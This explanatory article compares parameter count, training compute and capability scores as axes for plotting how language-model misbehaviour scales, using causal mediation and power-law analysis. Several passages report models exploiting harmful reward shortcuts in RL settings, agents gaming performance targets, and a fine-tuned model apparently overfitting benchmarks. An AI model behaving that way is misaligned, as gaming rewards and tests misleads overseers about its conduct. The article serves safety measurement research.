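# Choosing the axis for AI safety scaling trends: parameter count, training compute or capability score

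## What parameter count, training compute and capability scores each measure

A scaling trend in AI safety is a relationship between the size or capability of language models and how often they misbehave, for example by deceiving a user, agreeing with whatever the user already believes (sycophancy) or producing harmful text. Researchers usually measure the share of test prompts on which each model misbehaves and plot it against a measure of scale, of which three are common. Parameter count is the number of trained weights in a model, training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and a capability score is a single number that summarises its performance on tests of general ability.

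Researchers are interested in such trends mostly because large models are expensive to study. A small research group can fine-tune a model with one or ten billion weights many times, change its training data and inspect its internals, but can rarely afford to do the same with a trillion-weight model. So researchers study mechanisms in cheap models that they expect to matter in expensive ones, and rely on the trend to extend their findings to those models.

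Work on capability also extrapolates from small models to large ones. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters and fitted curves to the results. They used the curves to predict the best design for a training run with as much compute as that of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model of roughly the recommended size. Researchers who extend a trend in deception often can't test their prediction this way, because there may be no large model trained the same way as the small ones.

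### Parameter count

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one by passing each token through many layers of weights. In a dense model every token uses every weight, so one parameter count describes the model's size. Many of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which need both a total and an active parameter count. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. In an example from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a layer has 128 experts and each token uses four. Other tokens can go to other experts, so training can use all of them. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the weights that one token passes through.

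The amount of computation depends on a model's active parameter count, and stored knowledge depends on its total count, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its example is Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also has 13 billion active parameters but 284 billion in total, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The two models are therefore at the same point on an axis of active parameters but a factor of six apart on an axis of total parameters. The total and active counts differ even more in the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion and 104 billion. Extending a trend from a dense model with 8 billion parameters to Kimi K3 means extrapolating 350-fold by total parameters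 but 13-fold by active parameters.

It's not obvious whether the total or the active parameter count is the better measure for mixture-of-experts models. On the knowledge test in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, beat dense versions with the same number of active parameters, so the active count understates their capability, at least on knowledge. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a similar result for OLMoE, a small model with 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, which can outperform dense models that took six to seven times more compute to train. The total count probably overstates capability, since a dense model of the same total size would do far more computation on each token.

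### Training compute

For pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations per weight per token: about two on the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four on the backward pass that computes the corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues take the formula from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. It follows, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) writes it, that the growth rate of compute is the sum of the growth rates of N and D. A fourfold rise in compute could mean four times the weights, four times the text, or a doubling of both.

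For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the active parameter count, because only the active weights are used to process each token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the active count gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count instead gives 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 33 times too much. The approximation is otherwise fairly good. For Gopher it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues use 5.76 × 10²³, a difference too small to notice on a logarithmic axis.

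More importantly, the formula omits everything after pretraining. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained one student model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. 6ND includes none of that work, which is a problem for a plot of misaligned behaviour because developers do much of the shaping of a model's conduct in post-training. The formula also does not account for the quality of the text, so a token of spam counts as much as a token from a mathematics textbook. It also omits how long a model reasons before it answers. The V4 models have three reasoning-effort settings, which share the same weights and so the same pretraining compute. At the highest setting, the small V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, though it stays behind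 on knowledge.

Capability scores can differ widely between models with the same value of C. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an odd case among the many fine-tuned derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One derivative, named "Benchmaxx", scored 0.83 on a set of hard reasoning questions (BBH) and 0.48 on difficult competition mathematics, while the next-best scores were 0.36 and 0.08. Zhang and colleagues mention overfitting to the tests and leaked test questions as possible causes of such spikes, but didn't verify the cause. Either would also be a problem for a capability axis.

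### Capability scores

The simplest capability score is the result on a single benchmark, but it distinguishes poorly between models that score near the maximum. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 91.8% in late 2024, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had reached 96–97% by mid-2026. When a score like this is the horizontal axis, strong models bunch up at the right-hand edge, and any difference in how they behave looks like a very steep slope.

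Two models can also get the same score on one benchmark and very different scores on another. In Moonshot AI's published results, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both score 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SWE-Marathon, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3 scores 42.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 14.0.

Composite scores average out some of this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve benchmarks into one number per model, using the direction along which the models' scores vary most. These numbers are relative to the models in the sample, so adding or removing models can shift every score. The method also assumes that every model was tested on every benchmark, which becomes hard to arrange once old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones.

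The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets around that problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of component benchmarks at 41. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and estimates all of them together from the scores:

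expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the expected score changes as capability moves away from that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% credible interval for the other models. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they test, two models can be compared even if they share no test.

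ECI uses no information about compute, release date or developer, so if it turns out to rise with compute, the rise isn't an artefact of how Epoch built the index. However, it may leave out the small, cheap models that most safety experiments use. A model qualifies only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes a very small model that fails nearly every modern benchmark. According to a reply in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch also tends to prioritise frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is spottier.

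Epoch AI also warns that scores can move slightly when new data come in and that a highly specialised model may score low. It says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, which would overstate those models' ability.

A deeper objection is that no single number is enough. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the index with four skill axes, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent. However, when Zhang and colleagues broke six benchmarks down into independent components, three components explained about 95% of the variance between models, and only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. One number may therefore be nearly enough to describe the part of ability that grows with scale, even if it can't describe ability as a whole.

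### Where the axes disagree

Gopher and Chinchilla are old but remain the cleanest example. DeepMind used about the same compute to train both, but Gopher has more parameters and Chinchilla was trained on more text. The table compares them with the two DeepSeek models of 2026. The compute column is 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last column is MMLU accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

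| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 90.1% |

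Gopher and V4-Flash have almost the same total number of weights, but their MMLU scores differ by nearly 29 points. The two models with the fewest active parameters score highest. Training compute and the number of training tokens both put these four models in the same order as their scores, but that's partly luck in the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues found that, among pretrained models more broadly, those trained with more compute often score lower than those trained with less.

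Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Gopher and Chinchilla for truthfulness and toxicity. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5% without examples in the prompt. Across these two models, truthfulness falls as parameter count increases but rises with MMLU score. The models used nearly the same training compute, so plotting the scores against compute shows no meaningful trend. Mean toxicity in unprompted text was similar for both, at 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, so it looks about the same on any axis. Two models can't establish a trend for either measure, but they show that the sign of a slope can depend on the axis.

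Parameter count and capability score can also rank models from different developers differently. In the 2024 table from Ren and colleagues, Llama-3 8B Instruct has one fifth of the weights of Falcon 40B Instruct but a higher capability score (1.10 against 0.54). In a current example, V4-Flash-Base has fewer total and active parameters than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2-Base (671 billion total, 37 billion active), but scores higher on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (68.3 against 65.5). It scores lower on some, including MATH (57.4 against 60.5) and the programming test BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9), so using BigCodeBench alone as the capability axis would reverse the order of the two models.

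### Why the same size buys more ability each year

*CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models reason about other people's minds, reports that larger models are more accurate within one family and release period. This does not hold across release periods, since Qwen2.5-7B beats the older and larger Llama-2-13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

Zhang and colleagues measured this drift using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated what they call capability boundaries, the scores that 98% of models of a given size or pretraining compute don't exceed. They preferred this to the best observed score, which depends heavily on how many models people happened to train and on flukes like the Benchmaxx one. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose over the period from 0.03 to 0.94 on the hardest MATH problems and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. These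 values come from a fitted curve in size and time, and the early ones are presumably less reliable.

One likely reason newer models score higher at the same size is that they train on more text per parameter. Most of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022 had trained on about 300 billion tokens, and V4-Flash trained on over a hundred times as many. If this were the only cause, the improvement would disappear when scores were plotted against training compute instead of parameter count, and for some abilities it nearly does. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a boundary fitted against compute in one period still held for the next period's models to within two percentage points. Mathematics scores kept improving at fixed compute, and mathematics and instruction following are the two areas where post-training adds most. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's advantage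 over V3.2 to architecture, cleaner data and better optimisation.

Earlier estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary a lot. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates that capability per parameter among open base models doubles every three months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 7.8 months at the median, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

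The slope of score against parameter count changes with release date, as does the level. On the Noah's Ark knowledge test, dense Qwen3 models gain 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and dense Qwen3.5 models gain 14.8, although differences in post-training may explain part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that size affected the boundary more strongly late in their study period than early in it, on both MATH and MMLU-Pro. A plot against parameter count that pools several years of releases therefore mixes the effects of size and date, and correcting for date with a constant shift wouldn't be enough.

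### What closed models don't disclose

Developers of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude generally don't publish total or active parameter counts or the number of training tokens. The mix of training data, the compute used for reinforcement learning and the use of teacher models are also mostly unknown. According to the discussion under Epoch's launch post, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Even in a mostly open sample, Ren and colleagues could find or estimate compute for only 21 of 26 chat models.

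Outside estimates of active parameter count can be far off, even when a model's total size and number of experts are public, as they were for Kimi K3. After Moonshot AI announced the model but before it released the weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters. The model card later gave 104 billion.

Benchmark results are the only measurements outsiders can make on a closed model, so the strongest models can often be plotted only by capability score. These results describe a product, which may use more than one set of weights. When Moonshot AI ran SWE-Marathon on Claude Fable 5, 35% of the tasks triggered a fallback, which Moonshot thinks may have lowered the score.

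## What it means to ask whether scale or capability drives a change

Gopher and Chinchilla show that a trend can reverse when the horizontal axis changes, even though the models' behaviour stays the same. The plots don't directly show whether scale or capability "drives" a behaviour. Answering that requires knowing how the behaviour would change if a developer trained the same model with, say, ten times as many weights, and how much of that change would happen because the larger model is more capable.

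### What affects what

Statisticians approach questions like this with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. Scaling trends need four variables. Size is the parameter count, and capability is the model's general ability. The misalignment measure is whatever rate or score of misbehaviour stands on the vertical axis. The training recipe is the data, architecture and post-training that a model receives, apart from its size. The arrows are:

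- **Size → capability.** With the same recipe, a model with more weights usually scores higher on tests of ability.
- **Capability → misalignment measure.** A model that is better at working out what a user believes may also be better at flattering that user.
- **Size → misalignment measure.** Size may matter in ways that have nothing to do with ability. A larger network might, for instance, memorise more of the rare and unpleasant text in its training data.
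- **Recipe → size, capability and misalignment measure.** Developers choose sizes to suit their data and budget, better data raise capability, and safety training changes conduct directly.

There is decent evidence that a model's training recipe affects its behaviour separately from its capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested about 40 models from 12 developers and adjusted their safety rankings for capability. Differences between developers remained, with an effect size of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), where 0 means the developer makes no difference and 1 means it accounts for all the variation. The capability scores came from MMLU and GPQA, so some of the remaining differences could reflect abilities that those tests don't measure.

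Capability can increase or decrease misbehaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained eleven models by reinforcement learning in simulated settings where a harmful shortcut could earn reward. Larger models exploited the reward less in a therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size and −0.63 with capability) and more in an advice setting (+0.81 and +0.90). Whether capability makes models less aligned may therefore depend on the measure and the setting. In each setting, the correlations with size and capability have the same sign, so they do little to show which of the two matters.

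*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents under pressure to hit a performance target and found similar reversals between smaller and larger models of the same family. In the Qwen3.6 family, the much larger Max-Preview model was markedly safer than the 27-billion-parameter version, while in other families the larger model was less safe. The paper suggests that greater capability helps an agent find ways to game the target, but also helps it foresee the harm and refuse. This seems plausible, but the comparison depends on the training recipe staying constant within a family, which outsiders can't check for a proprietary model such as Max-Preview.

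### Total and direct effects

A two-line linear model makes the question precise. Let *s* be the base-10 logarithm of size, *c* the capability and *m* the misalignment measure, and let *i₁* and *i₂* be constants:

c = i₁ + a·s

m = i₂ + d·s + b·c

Here *a* is the capability gained from a tenfold increase in size. The slope *b* is the change in the measure per unit of capability when size stays fixed, and *d* is the change per tenfold increase in size when capability stays fixed. Putting the first line into the second gives

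m = (i₂ + b·i₁) + (d + a·b)·s

so that

total slope = direct slope + (size-to-capability slope × capability-to-measure slope).

The total effect of size, *d* + *a·b*, is the whole change that results from making the model larger. The direct effect, *d*, is the part that remains when capability doesn't change. The indirect effect, *a·b*, is the part that passes through capability. Psychologists use the same decomposition, as *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* explains, and call a variable in capability's position a mediator.

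"Size drives it" then means that *d* makes up most of the total, and "capability drives it" means that *a·b* does. Both probably contribute for many behaviours. The model also assumes that the relationships are linear and that *b* is the same at every size, but either assumption may fail for real behaviours.

### An invented example with two recipes

In this invented example, a researcher measures two recipes, A and B, at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Capability is log₁₀(N/1 billion) for recipe A, where N is the parameter count, and 0.5 higher at every size for recipe B because its data are better. The misalignment measure is 2 + 3 × capability if capability drives it, and 2 + 3 × log₁₀(N/1 billion) if size does.

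| Recipe | Parameters | Capability | Measure if capability drives it | Measure if size drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 10 billion | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 100 billion | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 1 billion | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| B | 10 billion | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| B | 100 billion | 2.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

If capability drives the change, the six models fall on two parallel lines when plotted against size, with B 1.5 points above A, and on one line when plotted against capability. If size drives it, they fall on one line against size and on two lines against capability, with B 1.5 points below A.

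A researcher who had only recipe A would see 2, 5 and 8 in both worlds, so couldn't tell them apart. Recipe B's measurements do differ between the worlds, but recipe B alone wouldn't settle the question either. In both worlds its measurements rise by 3 points with each tenfold increase in size, which also adds one unit of capability, and the researcher doesn't know in advance where the line should start. Within one family, size and capability rise together, so a good straight-line fit against either one is no evidence against the other.

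Two model families are enough to tell whether size or capability drives a change only if the training recipe has no direct effect on the measure. Suppose capability drives the behaviour, but recipe B also includes extra safety training that lowers the measure by 1.5 points at every size. Recipe B's models then score 2, 5 and 8, exactly as they would if size drove the behaviour. Both families would fall on one line when plotted against size, even though size has no direct effect.

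A family whose capability grows at a different rate would help separate the two explanations. If a recipe C gained 1.5 units of capability per tenfold increase in size, starting from 0, the measure would be 2, 6.5 and 11 if capability drives it, and 2, 5 and 8 if size does. Safety training that lowers the measure by the same amount at every size can't turn one slope into the other, but safety training that works better on larger models could.

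Real families do seem to differ in both ways. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) describes earlier work by Ruan and colleagues that gives each model family its own starting point and slope for converting training compute into capability. Kearns also ran a standard factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor dominated, and parameter count explained about 47% of its variance. Apart from noise, much of the rest presumably comes from differences in recipe. A mixed sample therefore contains the variation that a single family lacks, but that variation comes from the same recipes that may affect conduct directly. Kearns warns that the thesis's own statistical model, which treats size as upstream of capability, is purely observational and can't support causal claims.

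### What holding capability fixed does to the question

Researchers often try to separate size from capability by comparing models of different sizes at the same capability, either in matched pairs or by adding capability to a regression. Size affects behaviour through capability, so this removes that part of its effect. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call the resulting error overcontrol bias. In the capability-driven world above, the slope of the measure against size is 3 without the adjustment and 0 with it. Zero is the correct direct effect, but size still matters, since the 100-billion-parameter model scores 8 and the 1-billion-parameter model scores 2.

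*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an adjustment can inflate an effect or reverse its sign, depending on whether the direct and indirect effects point the same way, although many researchers expect it only to shrink the effect. In the paper's simulation, more education raises the risk of breast cancer directly but lowers it by making women less likely to smoke. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking gives an increase of 13 percentage points.

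The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *d* = +2, *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.5, so that capability makes models behave better and size itself makes them behave worse. The total slope is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so larger models misbehave slightly less overall. At fixed capability the slope is +2, so a larger model misbehaves more than an equally capable smaller one.

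It's also unclear what holding capability fixed would mean in practice. Cinelli and colleagues define the controlled direct effect as the effect of a change when an intervention holds the mediator, here capability, constant. A developer could train a 100-billion-parameter model to the ability of a 10-billion-parameter one by stopping early or by using worse data. Each method changes the training recipe, and the two resulting models might behave differently. There may therefore be more than one direct effect, but the linear model has only a single *d*.

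### Hidden common causes

A researcher who wants the direct effect of size can still get the wrong answer by comparing models of equal capability. Suppose that neither size nor capability affects the misalignment measure, which is 6 for every model unless the developer puts extra effort into post-training. Extra effort lowers the measure to 3 and raises capability by 1. A 10-billion-parameter model with extra effort then has a capability of 2 and a measure of 3, while a 100-billion-parameter model without it has the same capability and a measure of 6. Size appears to double the measure at equal capability, but the difference comes entirely from the extra post-training effort.

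This happens because the smaller model must have got its capability from something other than size, and here it came from the same effort that improved its conduct. Cinelli and colleagues treat this structure as a variation on their mediator example, in which adjusting for the mediator biases the direct effect. The total effect stays unbiased if the hidden cause is unrelated to size. In the example, if developers spread the extra effort evenly across sizes, a plain plot against size would correctly show a flat trend.

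Hidden causes can also affect size itself. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) shows which estimates each kind of hidden cause distorts. The middle column gives possible examples for language models.

| Hidden cause of | Possible example | Estimates it biases |
|---|---|---|
| Size and capability | Richer developers train larger models on better data | Total and indirect |
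| Size and misalignment measure | A developer gives its largest model extra safety training that leaves ability unchanged | Total and direct |
| Capability and misalignment measure | Post-training effort that raises ability and improves conduct | Direct and indirect |

A pooled sample of models from many developers probably has all three. They matter less within one family that shares a recipe, but there capability varies little independently of size. In regressions that control for capability, this problem appears as collinearity between size and capability.

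Capability scores also measure capability with error. Kearns treats benchmark scores as effects of an underlying capability, with added error from sources such as question wording and leaked answers. Cinelli and colleagues point out that adjusting for an effect of a variable only partly adjusts for the variable itself. So if a slope against size remains after adjusting for MMLU, size may have a direct effect, or MMLU may not measure some of what larger models can do.

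### Which axis suits which question

Smit and colleagues stress that whether an adjustment is right depends on the quantity a researcher wants to estimate. A developer who has tested models at 1, 10 and 70 billion parameters and is about to train one at 400 billion with the same recipe wants the total effect of scale. The new model will be more capable as well as larger, so the developer should plot the measure against size or training compute without adjusting for capability. Parameter count and compute give nearly the same forecast if the amount of training text follows the same rule at the new size. If the developer plans to use much more text per parameter, a plot against parameter count won't reflect that change.

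A capability score is usually more useful for comparing developers, or models released years apart, because each year's models are more capable at the same parameter count. A customer choosing between two similarly capable models wants to know which behaves better, and a plot against capability shows the difference as the vertical distance between them. This distance includes the effects of both safety training and size, which doesn't matter to the customer but is a problem for a researcher trying to explain the difference.

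Forecasting a larger model with a new recipe is harder. If several model families fall on one line when plotted against capability but on separate lines when plotted against size, capability is the better guide, and the reverse pattern favours size. But this test can identify the wrong cause, as in the recipe B example with extra safety training. Its forecast may still be reasonable as long as developers keep combining better data with better safety training in the same proportions.

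### How an exponent changes with the axis

Researchers often fit a power law, m = k·N^α, which is a straight line with slope α when both axes are logarithmic. Moving from parameters to compute changes α by an amount that depends on how much text the developer used at each size. If the number of training tokens D grows as N^δ, then the formula C ≈ 6ND makes compute grow as N^(1+δ), and

m ∝ C^(α/(1+δ)).

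Hoffmann and colleagues found that compute-optimal training doubles the number of tokens with each doubling of parameters, so δ = 1 and an exponent of 0.60 in parameters becomes 0.30 in compute. If every model size trains on the same text, δ = 0 and the exponent stays at 0.60. The Pythia open models, for example, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

Most families fit neither case exactly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that others have replicated the proportional rule, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the quality of the data. Developers may also ignore the rule on purpose, for example because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) points out that the rule prescribes about 205 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, and that recent models such as Llama 3 trained on roughly ten times the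 prescribed amount.

Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the choice of axis, because their total parameter count and training compute can grow at different rates. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro on almost the same number of tokens, so compute rises in proportion to the active parameter count. From Flash to Pro, compute rises by a factor of about 3.9 and the total parameter count by a factor of 5.6. Between these two models, an exponent of 0.60 in total parameters would be about 0.76 in compute.

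The choice of axis can decide whether a trend looks reassuring. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses a power law in parameter count N for the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target, for example the amount of safety training. If the budget for this work grows in proportion to N, the effort takes up a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1. If the budget grows as N^β, the share shrinks when the exponent is below β. With a hypothetical exponent of 1.5, safety work would take a growing share of a budget proportional to N. For the same models, it would take a shrinking share of pretraining compute if training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, because compute then grows as N².

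Canale also allows N to be a capability score, but such a score behaves differently from a count of parameters or operations. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of size, as in the invented example, a power law in size becomes an exponential curve in capability. The score may also have no natural zero. Epoch AI's index sets its two reference models at 130 and 150, and subtracting 100 from every score would leave the differences between models unchanged. But if some measure doubled between those two models, the fitted exponent would be 4.8 on the published scale and 1.4 on the shifted one. An exponent in a capability score, and whether it is above or below 1, therefore means little unless the score has a meaningful zero.

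### Why saturating scores bend the curve

Strong models' scores are compressed near the top of a benchmark, which makes a trend plotted against the score steeper. We can calculate how much steeper using the S-shaped score curve behind Epoch AI's index. Suppose a misalignment measure rises by exactly 3 points for each unit of ability, and the benchmark has a slope of 1. As ability rises from the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it, the score goes from 50% to 73%. From three units above to four, it goes from 95% to 98%. The slope of the measure against the score is about eight times as steep over the second interval, even though the measure rises by 3 points in both.

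A saturated score is also a poor way to hold capability fixed. Models at the top of the benchmark get similar scores even though their real ability, and whatever depends on it, continues to rise with size. A researcher comparing them would find that larger models behave differently at the same score and could mistake this for a direct effect of size.

Undoing the curve before plotting is a partial remedy. Kearns uses the transformation log[(score − g)/(1 − score)], where *g* is the score from random guessing, such as 0.5 on two-choice questions. Without *g*, small models that only guess would seem to have some ability. On the 19 reasoning tasks, the transformation lowered a standard measure of misfit for the factor model from 0.088 to 0.062. But it makes noise worse near the maximum. On a test where *g* is 0, moving from 98% to 99% shifts the transformed score by 0.70, while moving from 50%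 to 51% shifts it by 0.04, so one more correct answer on a 100-question test can move a strong model a long way along the axis.

The vertical axis also has limits. Canale notes that a count of successful attacks can't follow a power law once it nears the number of attempts. An attack success rate that flattens at 95% may have done so only because it is close to 100%.

### Sums of power laws

A misalignment measure often adds up several kinds of failure, and each may grow at its own rate. Canale proves that when the total is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients, fits on small models underestimate the exponent at large sizes. The local exponent, which is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes at a given size, is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each kind of failure's share of the total at that size. As models grow, the fastest-growing kind takes up more of the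 total and pulls the average upward. The local exponent rises at a rate equal to the variance of the separate exponents, computed with the same weights. Because a variance can't be negative, the curve bends upward unless all the exponents are equal, in which case it is straight.

An invented case shows how large the error can be. Let *n* be the number of parameters in billions, and let a fixed search find 9n^0.2 failures of a slow-growing kind and n of a fast-growing kind:

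| Parameters | Slow-growing failures | Fast-growing failures | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.28 |
| 10 billion | 14 | 10 | 24 | 0.53 |
| 100 billion | 23 | 100 | 123 | 0.85 |

A straight line fitted to these three totals on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.54. It predicts about 380 failures at one trillion parameters, while the formula gives 1,036.

Undetected failures make the underestimate worse if they grow at least as fast as detected ones. In Canale's toy model, a fit over the smallest sizes gave an exponent of 0.91, while the eventual exponent was 1.15 for failures developers could see and 1.30 when unseen failures were included. Canale chose those growth rates for illustration and didn't measure them, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about real models.

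The proof requires the separate exponents to stay fixed and every term to be positive. If some kinds of failure level off or disappear in larger models, a fit on small ones can overestimate the later trend instead. Canale recommends reporting the slopes between neighbouring sizes alongside the overall fit. In the invented case, the slope between 10 and 100 billion parameters is 0.70, which is still below the eventual value of 1 but closer to it than the fitted 0.54. If the slopes fell from one pair of sizes to the next, that would suggest saturation, and the fitted line would be more likely to predict too many failures than too few.

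## Correlations between safety benchmarks and capability across many models

The simplest way to check whether a safety measure follows capability is to score a few dozen models on both and compare the rankings, as Ren and colleagues did in *Safetywashing* (NeurIPS 2024). Safetywashing is their word for presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can advertise safer models without doing any safety work.

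The language models in the analysis are open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was added to a reduced version of the analysis, scored clearly above the rest, and today's models are far stronger still. The correlations come from one generation of models, and some have probably changed since.

### How the correlations work

The capability score is the composite of twelve benchmarks described earlier, which include MMLU, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. Ren and colleagues rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varies most between models:

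capability score of model *i* = w₁·zᵢ₁ + w₂·zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂·zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, which is larger for benchmarks that separate the models well. This first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have had no chat training. A plain average would probably give similar results, as co-author adamk suggested in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong.

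The next step is to compute the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. This statistic replaces every score with its rank. It is 100% if both rankings are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they're unrelated. Because only the order counts, stretching or compressing an axis doesn't change the result, so saturated scores, which bend a fitted curve, are less of a problem here. But a rank correlation gives no slope or exponent, so it can't be used to forecast how often a larger model will misbehave.

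Ren and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with training compute, for the 21 chat models that had a published or estimated figure.

Every benchmark is scored so that a higher score means a safer model. The jailbreak score, for example, is the share of attacks that fail. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models look safer, and a negative correlation means that they look less safe. On a plot with the rate of misbehaviour on the vertical axis, the signs would be reversed.

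For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treat correlations below 40% as low.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

The table gives results for chat models, ordered by correlation with capability.

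| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Inference questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
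| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-optimised attack text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous) | Avoiding biased guesses | −37.3% | −17.5% |
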